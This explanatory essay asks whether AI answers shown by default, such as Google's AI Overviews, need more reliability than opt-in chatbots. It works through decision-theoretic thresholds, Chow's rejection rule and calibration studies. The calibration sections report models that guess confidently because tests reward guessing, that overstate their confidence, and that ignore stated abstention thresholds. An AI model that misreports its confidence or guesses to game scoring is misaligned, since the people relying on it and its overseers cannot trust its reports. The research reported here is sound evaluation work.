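# Should the Required Reliability of an AI Answer Depend on Where It Is Displayed?

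## Where AI answers appear and what "required reliability" means

Search engines, phones and chat assistants now show people AI-written answers. Suppose someone wants to know whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on the blood thinner warfarin. It generally is not, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. If they type the question into Google, they may get an AI Overview, a summary that usually appears at the top of the ordinary search results page. They could instead ask in AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface, or in a standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT. They could also see the answer without asking, if an app sends a one-line AI summary of a health story to their phone's lock screen.

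A surface is a place in a product where an AI answer appears, and the same answer might appear on several. Some people think a company should have to be surer of an answer before putting it above search results or on a lock screen than before giving it to somebody who opened a chat to ask. In this debate, required reliability means how likely it must be that an answer is correct before the company may display it.

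### Four properties of a surface

Complaints about AI Overviews tend to lump together four facts: nobody requested the summary, it occupies the most visible spot on the page, users cannot switch it off, and billions of people use the service. Each is a separate reason that might justify a higher standard, and other places where AI answers appear share only some of them.

Default placement is the display of an AI answer that readers did not ask for and will get unless they act to avoid it. AI Overviews are the standard case. The searcher asked a question, but of a search engine, which for decades returned a list of pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) contrasts this with chatbots, which people choose to use, and adds that many searchers may not realize a machine wrote what they are reading. Some cases are harder to classify. Attaching a photo or file to an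 ordinary search automatically moves the user into AI Mode, according to *Google Search*, a 2026 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Google's May 2026 announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, describes "information agents" that watch the web for a topic the user has picked and send an alert when something changes. The user asked for alerts in general but did not request each one.

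Prominence is how much of a reader's attention a position attracts compared with the other content on the page or screen. An AI Overview sits above the ordinary results and, in some layouts, above Google's own ads. A chatbot's answer fills the window, so almost nothing competes with it. Opt-in chat, where the reader chooses to open an AI assistant and question it, is therefore at least as prominent as an AI Overview, and a rule based on prominence alone would cover it too. A notification is only a line or two long, but it can interrupt whatever the person was doing.

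Whether people can turn a surface off depends partly on who they are. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that the summaries, like other core search features, "cannot be turned off". Users can pick a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*, still found only workarounds in October, and Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, made the same complaint in November. France may be an exception. When the feature arrived there in July, L'Internaute's *AI Overviews* (2026) told readers they could disable it.

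*Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, Google said US schools could switch each of its tools on or off, but a school opting out of AI altogether would also lose Google Search, because search now has AI built in. Later that month, Los Angeles school officials disabled the AI summaries on school-issued devices, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (ABC News, 2026). AI Mode has no off switch either, although users normally have to click to enter it. Parents and schools can block Gemini, Google's standalone chatbot, which Common Sense Media treats as a critical difference from search.

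The last property is exposure, the number of people who see an answer or use a service. AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion users, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Search Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade in 25 Years* (2026), which covered Google's developer conference that May. Common Sense Media's 2026 census found that 75% of American teens and tweens use the AI answers in search results. Opt-in services also have very large audiences. Google announced that AI Mode passed one billion monthly users within a year of its launch. *Google Search AI Update at IO 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT at roughly 900 million weekly users, but this figure should be treated as approximate because it comes from another company's marketing blog. These counts can't be added together because they cover different periods and many people use more than one service. They do show that choosing to open a chat is no longer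 a minority habit, and that an argument based on audience size applies to chatbots almost as much as to search.

The number of people who use a service is also different from the number who see a particular mistake. Common Sense Media's testers got different answers to the same question from one search to the next, whereas a misprint in an encyclopedia is the same for every reader. A wrong sentence about warfarin might appear to a few people or to a great many, and we can't tell which from the user count.

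| Surface | Did the reader request the answer? | Prominence | Can the reader turn it off? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overview | No; they requested search results | High: above the other results | Generally no; a filter hides it after each search | 2.5 billion users |
| AI Mode | Usually, by clicking into it | High: the answer is the main content | No, but they can leave it unopened | Over 1 billion users a month |
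| Standalone chatbot | Yes | High: the answer fills the window | They can leave it unopened; parents and schools can block Gemini | ChatGPT: roughly 900 million users a week |
| Phone notification | Not at that moment, though sometimes through an earlier request | Brief, but it interrupts | Yes, in the phone's or app's settings | Varies by app; Google planned its agents for paying subscribers first |

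### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google's systems first determine whether to show a summary. Most searches do not get one, and Xu and colleagues note that Google does not disclose the exact criteria.

The remaining steps appear in Google's documentation page *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which Schwartz (2026) quoted at length in November in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The system takes the ranked results for the search, checks that they are relevant, and passes snippets of those pages to a version of Google's Gemini model. The system may also run related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". For the warfarin question, these might cover bleeding risk or alternative painkillers. The model then writes a summary from the retrieved material, and the system attaches links to pages that are supposed to support it.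 Because of the extra searches, the links can go well beyond the visible results. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

Engineers call this general method retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot that answers without retrieval produces its reply from statistical patterns stored in the model's parameters during training. The reply can therefore be out of date or include details that no source contains. A retrieval system can make the same mistakes, and it can also misread a reliable page or faithfully summarize an unreliable one. But it gives the reader links to check.

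This difference in method does not match the difference in placement. AI Mode also retrieves and cites pages, and standalone chatbots can search the web. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported in November that AI Mode's default model also handles the hardest AI Overview questions. Since the underlying technology is often much the same, any reason to hold AI Overviews to a stricter standard than chat has to come from how people encounter them.

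### What reliability measures

Accuracy is the share of answers, or of claims within answers, that are true. For example, the claim "normal doses of ibuprofen are safe with warfarin" is inaccurate because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin.

Source support is a separate matter of whether the pages an answer cites say what the answer says. The true sentence about bleeding lacks source support if its link leads to an article about warfarin and leafy vegetables. The false sentence has source support if it cites a web page that calls the combination safe. Xu and colleagues reported that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews. This figure measures source support, so it is not an error rate.

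Abstention means displaying no AI answer, or only links, when confidence is too low. Whether this protects readers depends on the fallback, which is what they would have seen or done without the AI answer. For the warfarin question, the fallback might be a hospital's page on drug interactions, but it can also be much worse. When one of Common Sense Media's testers typed "I feel like I am a burden to my family", AI Mode returned only links, and some led to forums where users discuss suicidal thoughts. The organization objected to the unpredictable quality of these results. For such searches, it considers a curated resource, like Google's existing crisis support box, safer than AI-written text.

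A reliability threshold is the minimum probability of being correct at which an answer may be displayed. With a threshold of 95%, a system displays an answer about warfarin if it estimates a 97% chance that the answer is correct, and abstains if it estimates 90%. The threshold applies to each answer separately, so it differs from the average accuracy of all displayed answers. If a system has a 99% chance of answering each of 80 questions correctly and an 80% chance for each of 20 others, it will get about 95 right and 5 wrong by answering them all. With a threshold of 90%, it answers only the 80 easier questions and gets about one wrong. Accuracy rises from about 95% to 99% without any improvement in the model, but 20 people get no AI answer, and about 16 of them would have received a correct one.

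All this assumes that the system's confidence can be trusted. Answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct must be correct about 80% of the time. If the system is overconfident, many of its answers will pass a strict threshold and still be wrong.

### Who does the requiring

A legal minimum is a level of reliability that a statute or regulator sets in advance and that can be enforced before anyone is harmed. For example, a law could ban health summaries above search results unless they had at least a 98% chance of being correct.

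A company's internal bar is the level of reliability it chooses to require of its own product. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists "high confidence in the quality of the responses" as a condition for showing an AI Overview but gives no number. Google can raise or lower this bar at any time, and outsiders can't easily tell when it does.

Courts usually apply a standard of care after an injury. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took the care that a reasonable company would have taken in the circumstances. It may consider how likely and how serious the harm was, and how easily the company could have prevented it. It doesn't have to use a percentage. A company might satisfy every statute and its own internal bar and still lose, so "Google should be held to a higher standard" can mean quite different things depending on whether the speaker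 means statutes, the company's internal bar, or the court's standard of care.

### A moving boundary

The division between default placement and opt-in chat has never been stable for long. AI Overviews began in May 2023 as an experiment that users had to join, and became a standard part of US search a year later, according to Rijo's *Explaining AI Overviews* (2026). AI Mode also started as an opt-in experiment, in March 2025. Google wrote at the time that AI Mode would not always get things right, and gave this as the reason for keeping it opt-in and making people click to reach it. Google therefore treated the reader's choice as grounds for tolerating more mistakes, at least in an early product.

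In May 2026 Google connected AI Overviews to AI Mode by adding an "Ask anything" box under the overviews. A follow-up question typed there opens AI Mode and keeps the context of the original search. Google's Robby Stein called the result "one seamless AI Search experience", in a post that gihyo.jp (2026) reproduced. A reader who uses the box has requested the AI Mode answer but not the overview, and a mistake in the overview can carry over into the conversation.

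Google has kept changing the arrangement since then. *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in August that some summaries now open automatically, pushing the ordinary results further down. *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* (Schwartz, 2026) described a related test that put chat-style answers in the default placement, giving searchers a much fuller answer, like one from AI Mode, without their clicking "Show more".

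In November, Google tested making AI Mode both less and more prominent. *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a test that removed the AI Mode tab and the "Ask anything" box. *Google tests table-style questions in AI Overviews that lead to AI Mode* (Patel, 2026) describes another that placed a set of questions inside AI Overviews, ending in a button that leads to AI Mode. By the end of the month, a button on Google's home page switched back and forth between ordinary search and AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*). It is hard to say where this will settle. A rule that named "AI Overviews" and "AI Mode" could be out of date within months, so a lasting rule would probably have to refer to what the reader did to get the answer.

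### The main positions

People who want a higher standard for default placement argue that a company should be surer of an answer when it shows it to readers who did not ask for it. Common Sense Media leans this way, since it counts the missing off switch against Google and says that it holds "information infrastructure" to a high standard, although it judges AI Mode by that standard too. Others favor one standard everywhere, because a false statement about warfarin can do the same damage wherever someone reads and believes it. A third view sets the standard by the stakes of the question, so that on any surface an answer about drug interactions would need more certainty than one about a film's running time. Google's 2025 document partly follows this approach by setting stricter requirements for sources on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and finance. These views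 can be combined. For instance, someone could hold that stakes matter most but that default placement should still raise the standard if it makes people less likely to check.

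## How the cost of a wrong answer sets the accuracy needed

Readers who rely on an uncertain answer gain if it is right and lose, often much more, if it is wrong. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a formula for how reliable an answer must be to be worth displaying, based on these gains and losses. The formula also shows that displaying answers by default can raise this threshold by making readers worse at spotting mistakes, but that a large audience usually makes no difference.

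### Deriving the threshold

The formula needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that the answer is right.
- b is what a reader gains by relying on a right answer instead of the fallback.
- h is what a reader loses by relying on a wrong answer instead of the fallback.
- rc is the chance that a reader relies on the answer if it is right.
- rw is the chance that a reader relies on the answer if it is wrong.

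Readers catch some mistakes, so reliance needs two figures, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Someone whose doctor once warned them about painkillers might reject a summary that calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin, but accept one that calls it dangerous. A reader who ignores the answer gets the fallback, and so neither gains nor loses.

The expected gain from displaying the answer is p × rc × b, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × rw × h. The company should display the answer only if the gain is larger, which means:

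p > (rw × h) / (rc × b + rw × h)

The same condition is easier to interpret as odds:

p / (1 − p) > (rw / rc) × (h / b)

The odds that the answer is right must be greater than the product of two ratios. The first is how readily people rely on wrong answers relative to right ones, and the second is the harm from a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one.

Suppose a wrong answer about warfarin does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, so b = 1 and h = 10. The table shows the threshold for several levels of reliance, and the average outcome if the company displays an answer that is 88% likely to be right.

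| Reliance on right answers (rc) | Reliance on wrong answers (rw) | Threshold | Average result of displaying an 88% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | Gain of 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | Loss of 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | Loss of 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | Loss of 0.10 |

### What placement can change

When readers rely on right and wrong answers equally, the threshold is about 0.91 whether they rely on 30% of answers or 90%. So if a prominent position only made readers rely more on right and wrong answers alike, it would not change the threshold, because the benefit and the harm would grow in the same proportion.

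Placement matters if it changes rw relative to rc. Perhaps people who open a chat to ask about warfarin read the reply carefully and catch half of the mistakes, while people who glance at a summary above search results catch only a fifth. The threshold would then be about 0.85 in chat and 0.90 above the results, so the permitted chance of error would be a third lower above the results (about 10% rather than 15%). Experiments would be needed to show whether placement affects people this way.

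Unless readers rely on wrong answers more readily than on right ones, the threshold can't exceed h / (b + h), which is 0.91 in this example. A company that knows nothing about its readers' checking habits could use that figure on every surface to err on the side of caution. But a wrong answer can sometimes be more persuasive than a right one, for instance because it is reassuring, and then the figure would be too low.

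The stakes of the question usually matter more than how careful the reader is. With equal reliance, the threshold is 0.5 if a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good, as might be true of a film's running time. It rises to 0.99 if the harm is 100 times the good. The thresholds for careful and careless readers in the table differ by much less.

Placement can also change h and b through the fallback. Suppose that learning the truth about warfarin is worth 1 to a reader, learning nothing is worth 0, and acting on a false answer is worth −9. If the fallback teaches the reader nothing, b = 1, h = 9 and the threshold is 0.90. If the fallback is a clear hospital page that most readers half absorb, worth 0.5, a right AI answer adds less and a wrong one does more harm, so the threshold rises to 0.95. If it is a misleading forum worth −1, the threshold falls to 0.80. An AI Overview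 therefore has to be more reliable when the results beneath it are good. But this may not make the thresholds for search and chat very different, because someone whose chatbot declines to answer can search and find the same hospital page.

Notifications are a clearer case because their readers were not looking for anything, so a right answer may bring them little. If b is only 0.2 and h is still 10, the threshold is 0.98. But readers with no decision to make may also not act on a false headline, which would make h smaller too.

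The formula counts only the effects on readers. Anyone who thinks that a mistake in an answer the reader didn't request also wrongs the reader, regardless of its effects, would have to add that wrong to h.

### Why audience size cancels out

An answer doesn't need to be more certain just because more people will see it. If N people see it, the expected gain is N × p × rc × b and the expected loss is N × (1 − p) × rw × h. N multiplies both, so it doesn't affect which is larger. If showing the answer to one person does more harm than good on average, so does showing it to a billion similar people, and the same holds if it does more good than harm.

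Exposure does change how much the company should spend on accuracy. Raising accuracy by one percentage point prevents 10,000 wrong answers for a service that displays a million answers, and 10 million for one that displays a billion. With rc = 0.9 and rw = 0.8, replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth 8.9 units on average: 0.9 in added benefit and 8 in avoided harm. The improvement is worth 89,000 units to the smaller service's readers and 89 million to the larger one's. If the improvement costs the equivalent of a million units in engineering and testing, only the larger service should pay for it.

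So two services can have the same threshold and still differ in how accurate they ought to be. The one with more readers has reason to buy better models and test them more, so its answers should be more accurate. This is a good argument for expecting high accuracy from both AI Overviews and ChatGPT.

### When audience size does matter

The cancellation assumes that gains and losses grow in proportion to the number of readers, which isn't always true. If one person reads a false report that their bank is failing and withdraws their savings, they waste an afternoon. If 100,000 people do it on the same morning, the bank may fail, which would also hurt customers who never saw the report. If wide exposure doubled the harm per reader from 10 to 20, the threshold would rise from 0.91 to 0.95, assuming equal reliance. A wrong evacuation route or closing time for polling stations could have similar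 effects.

The benefit of correct answers can also grow more slowly than the audience, which raises the accuracy needed. For example, a correct tip about an uncrowded beach is worth less once everyone has read it. Other benefits grow faster than the audience. A correct instruction to keep a road clear for ambulances works best if every driver follows it.

It also matters whether readers all see the same mistake. Suppose a million people read one answer that has a 1% chance of being wrong. Most likely nobody is misled, but there is a 1% chance that everyone who relies on it is. If they each read a separate answer with its own 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 of the answers will almost certainly be wrong. The expected number of people who read a wrong answer is the same in both cases, so the threshold is also the same if harm is proportional to that number. Someone who especially wants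 to avoid disasters would still demand more certainty in the first case. AI answers fall between the two cases, because the wording can change from one search to the next and many versions may draw on the same bad page.

Wide exposure can also reduce harm. A mistake that many people see is more likely to reach somebody who recognizes and reports it than one in a private chat, which may never be discovered. Overall, there is a case for holding any service with a large audience to a higher accuracy threshold on particular topics, such as bank failures, elections and emergencies.

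### A cutoff for each answer or an average for the surface

People who call for "95% accuracy" often seem to mean the average across all the answers displayed in one place. Requiring each answer to be at least 95% likely to be correct can lead to very different results.

Suppose half of a system's answers are each 99% likely to be right and the other half 83%, for an average of 91%. A rule requiring an average of 90% would let the company display all of them, while a rule requiring 90% for each answer would allow only the first half.

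With b = 1, h = 10 and readers who rely on every answer, the better half produces an average gain of 0.89 per answer and the worse half an average loss of 0.87. Displaying everything therefore passes the average test, with a gain of just 0.01 per answer, even though the worse half cancels nearly all the benefit of the better half. The company could also raise its average by answering more easy questions, without withdrawing any of the answers that are 83% accurate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* makes the general point that where mistakes do serious harm, estimating when a model is wrong can matter as much as its average performance.

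The practical advantage of averages is that outsiders can measure them. A regulator could collect 1,000 displayed answers and check them. To verify a cutoff, the regulator would need to know the system's confidence in each answer.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow analyzed machines that recognize patterns, such as printed characters, and can refuse to classify unclear examples. In the standard version of his rule, a correct classification costs 0, a mistake costs 1, and a refusal costs c, which is between 0 and 1. If the machine has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so it should answer only if p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which means the machine should answer only if p is above 0.8. It should answer at both 0.88 and 0.96, so the rule doesn't require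 distinguishing between them.

This is the same formula in different units. A right answer avoids the penalty for refusing, so b = c. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1 instead of c, so h = 1 − c. With equal reliance, h / (b + h) then equals 1 − c. When a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1/11, or about 0.09.

The penalty for refusing can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). When an AI declines to answer, it does little harm if the user turns to a good hospital page instead, but much more if they turn to a misleading forum. Chow's rule therefore gives no reason to use a single threshold for a whole surface.

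### Confidence targets for language models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argued that models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This makes h = 0 in the formula, so the threshold is zero and a model scores best by always guessing.

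"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes putting a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The warfarin example, with a penalty of 10, corresponds to a target of about 91%.

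*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models whose ranking depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. On 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

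These targets are meant for tests and don't establish what the target should be in a real product. Kalai and colleagues wrote that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their 2026 paper adds that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The company has to choose one for them, and it could take into account where the answer will appear.

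Telling a model the threshold may not be enough to make it comply. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. It helped to have the model write two answers independently and abstain if they disagreed.

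Smaller models did worse in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tested 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a target of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The wording of the prompt therefore affected abstention far more than the target did. These models are much weaker than the ones in commercial search, but the result suggests that frequent abstention doesn't prove a system follows its threshold.

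### Why a cutoff needs calibrated confidence

A company can instead apply the cutoff itself, by asking the system how confident it is in each answer and withholding answers that fall below the cutoff. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the system is right.

Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities stop the rule from giving the best balance between mistakes and refusals.

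Overconfidence can make a cutoff useless. In the September 2026 audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. If a company trusted the 98% figure, these answers would pass a 91% threshold. With b = 1, h = 10 and full reliance, each would cause an average net harm of 0.98 units. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

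Other results are better, though they vary a good deal by task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that some models released by June 2026 overstated their accuracy by up to 29 percentage points when telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The same model was 16 points overconfident in the September audit, so good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

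ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models, since superseded, on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and guessing at random while admitting it scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the admitted guesser, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation. This could be a problem for search, where the sheer number of queries gives companies a reason to use small, cheap models.

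### Ranking, recalibration and web search

A badly calibrated system can still be useful if it is more confident when it is right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open problems in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62% across 87 problems, but it resolved only 9 (10%). It resolved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The estimates were therefore helpful for deciding which problems to try first, but they would have failed as a 75% cutoff, because 13 of the 17 problems that passed would have gone unresolved. Predicting success on a research problem is also harder than judging an answer already written, so the gap between confidence and accuracy may not be the same size in search.

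If the ranking is good, a company can correct the system's stated confidence. It tests the system on questions with known answers, measures how often it is right at each level of stated confidence, and replaces the stated confidence with that rate. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that this reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.618 to 0.029 on one set of factual questions.

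The correction may not work on different questions, though. Moon found that a cutoff tuned on one set of trivia questions performed poorly on another at a threshold of 75%. A company would probably need to recalibrate separately for search and chat, since people ask them different things, and again whenever it changed the model.

Recalibration also can't help if confidence is unrelated to correctness. In that case every answer gets roughly the same corrected figure, so either all of them pass the cutoff for display or none do. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of five of six leading models either gave no useful information about whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. The task was unusual, judging an author's age from their writing, so the result is probably weak evidence about how models do on drug interactions.

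The evidence closest to AI Overviews comes from *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a paper since updated with tests from August 2026. Kale asked four models 783 factual questions with and without web search. Searching raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 73% to 87% and calibration error from 0.08 to 0.21. Kale concludes that access to search makes models overconfident. If the figures cover the same questions, overconfidence can't fully explain GPT-5's calibration error, because a model that is right 91% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than 9 points on average. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that search makes a system's confidence more trustworthy. Kale recommends combining a system's confidence with other signals, such as whether the sources agree.

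*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, which their stated confidence largely fails to reflect. A company that runs its own model could read this information directly, and it may be a better signal than stated confidence. Developers can also train models to report confidence more honestly. *DualStake* (2026) describes methods that reward a model both for right answers and for a good Brier score. A model gets its best expected Brier score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

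Outsiders usually have no access to this. Kalai and colleagues suggest a test that needs only the model's answers. The tester asks the same questions at several confidence targets and compares how often the model is right and wrong at each. An auditor could do this with a chatbot by writing the target into the question. AI Overviews offer no comparable setting, so an auditor would need Google's cooperation.

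## Arguments from choice, trust and responsibility

The threshold formula counts only what readers gain or lose by relying on an answer. Many critics of AI Overviews object instead that Google should not have put AI answers in front of people who came for search results. Their arguments appeal to choice, trust, responsibility and the protection of vulnerable readers. All of them give some support to a higher standard for answers shown by default, but several also apply to chatbots or support a remedy other than greater accuracy.

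### Readers who didn't ask and can't refuse

1. A company that exposes people to a risk they did not choose and can't easily avoid should keep that risk lower than one people take on willingly.
2. Readers of AI Overviews did not request an AI answer and generally can't turn the feature off, while people who use a chatbot chose to open it.
3. So AI Overviews should be more reliable than chatbots.

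The first premise matches how people treat other risks. We let adults climb dangerous mountains, but we wouldn't let an employer run an office that killed as many people.

Common Sense Media comes closest to making the argument from choice. It gave Google's AI search features its worst rating, "Unacceptable", and the Gemini chatbot its second-worst, "High Risk". It attributed the difference partly to the control that parents and schools have over Gemini, which parents must switch on for children under 13. But it also credited Gemini with better safeguards, such as directing users who disclose a crisis to human help, so the ratings don't show how much choice alone should count.

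The second premise is most convincing in schools, where students often can't choose their own device or search engine. *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that Google's decision to withdraw Search from schools that refuse AI frustrated parents and educators. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) reported that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and other critics accused the company of trying to pressure schools into using AI. Bridie Lee, a leader of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens LA, told ABC News that this was "Big Tech attempting to strongarm tech policy without anyone's consent".

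Google can answer that nobody has to read the summary, because searchers can scroll past it or pick the Web filter. But the filter may come too late, and people who don't realize that a machine wrote the summary have no reason to avoid it. A better reply is that the argument supports an off switch more than it supports greater accuracy, which at best compensates for the lack of a switch. Most of the complaint would disappear if Google added a switch, even if AI Overviews made as many mistakes as before. Lee would probably still object if Google instead made AI Overviews almost perfect, since Lee also complains that AI is hurting learning.

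### Trust earned by the search engine

1. Years of useful results have taught people to trust what Google puts at the top of the page.
2. People extend this trust to AI Overviews, which haven't earned it.
3. A company that benefits from such trust should make its answers as reliable as readers assume they are.
4. So AI Overviews need a higher standard than a chatbot, which has no such history behind it.

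David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, made a version of this argument to Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. He said the mistakes arrive with "the visual authority of the world's most trusted search engine", and that putting an AI answer first amounts to telling people to trust it, despite the small disclaimer. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, thought moving the answers to a separate tab would be "slightly" better.

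Olivier Toubia, a business professor at Columbia University, replied in the same article that companies already warn users about mistakes and advise them to check, so users share the blame. This argument is only partly persuasive, because Common Sense Media found that Google's warning did not always appear, and a reader who checks every summary loses most of the time the summaries were supposed to save.

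A more serious problem for the argument is that chatbots also attract trust they haven't earned. AI Mode and Gemini both carry Google's name. Wording also affects trust. In an experiment Sap worked on, people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an answer. When the opening expressed certainty, nearly 90% trusted it, and when it expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves. A chatbot can sound certain as easily as an AI Overview can. Justifying different standards for the two requires evidence that the top of a results page adds trust beyond what the brand and the wording produce.

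### Google's choice and Google's profit

1. A company that decides to expose people to a risk, and makes money by doing so, is more responsible for the harm than one that supplies what people request.
2. Google decides which searches get an AI Overview and sells advertising on the same pages.
3. So Google should meet a higher standard for AI Overviews than a company whose chatbot answers on request.

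Xu and colleagues provide evidence for the second premise, though they don't argue for an accuracy threshold. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026 and got AI Overviews for 13.7% of them, with markedly lower rates on politically sensitive topics. Google can evidently choose when to withhold a summary. Its own ads kept appearing on pages with AI Overviews, while at least half of the web pages cited in the summaries carried display ads, which earn nothing from readers who don't click through.

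However, companies that make chatbots also choose to release them, decide when they will answer, and make money from them. A request can even increase the responsibility of whoever answers it. A pharmacist who tells a customer the wrong dose can't excuse the mistake by saying the customer asked. If anything, the pharmacist had more reason to expect that somebody would act on the answer. Profit gives Google the means to pay for accuracy and a motive to display too many answers, but selling an ad beside bad advice doesn't increase the harm to a reader who follows it.

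Only one part of the argument holds up, which is that Google can withhold a doubtful AI answer more easily than a chatbot can. People who search Google came for links, and they still get them. When a chatbot declines to answer, its user has nothing until they look elsewhere.

### Children and people who can't tell

1. A product should be safe enough for the least capable people who are likely to use it.
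2. Default placement reaches children, and adults who don't know that AI wrote the text. People who open a chatbot usually know what it is, and parents can often block it.
3. So default placement needs a higher standard.

Common Sense Media wants Google to set its minimum standard "for the youngest user who can reach the product". It argues that young people are still learning to judge sources and that AI Overviews present right and wrong answers in the same confident format. Xu and colleagues found that searches worded as questions produced an AI Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. They are concerned that inexperienced searchers will see more AI answers if they are more likely to type full questions, but the study did not measure who was searching.

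The best reply is that a company can protect these readers without changing the standard for everybody. Google knows the age of users who sign in, and Common Sense Media itself recommends turning off AI search features by default for children's and school accounts. Adults who can't tell that AI wrote a summary would benefit from a clearer label. A stricter threshold for all readers would help both groups but also withhold answers from people who can judge them.

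Children use opt-in chatbots too. In August 2026 Google turned on Gemini for many American schoolchildren, according to ABC News, and in November it announced that Gemini would be off by default. The students still had to open the chatbot, but neither they nor their parents had necessarily asked for access to it.

### The case for one standard everywhere

Someone who takes ibuprofen with warfarin because of a false answer faces the same risk of bleeding whether the answer came from an AI Overview or a chatbot. If a standard is meant to prevent harm, and the harm is the same in both places, the standard should be the same too.

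Common Sense Media's crisis tests apply the same standard to AI Overviews and AI Mode, based on the stakes. To pass, each must recognize at least 95% of clear disclosures of a mental health crisis. AI Overviews offered a hotline or medical referral in 58% of these cases and AI Mode in 77%, so both failed. The tests measure whether a system recognizes danger, not whether its answers are accurate.

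The weakness in the equal-harm argument is that readers may catch fewer mistakes on one surface than on the other, so answers there would need to be more reliable. For anyone who cares only about harm, placement should therefore matter only if it changes how people behave.

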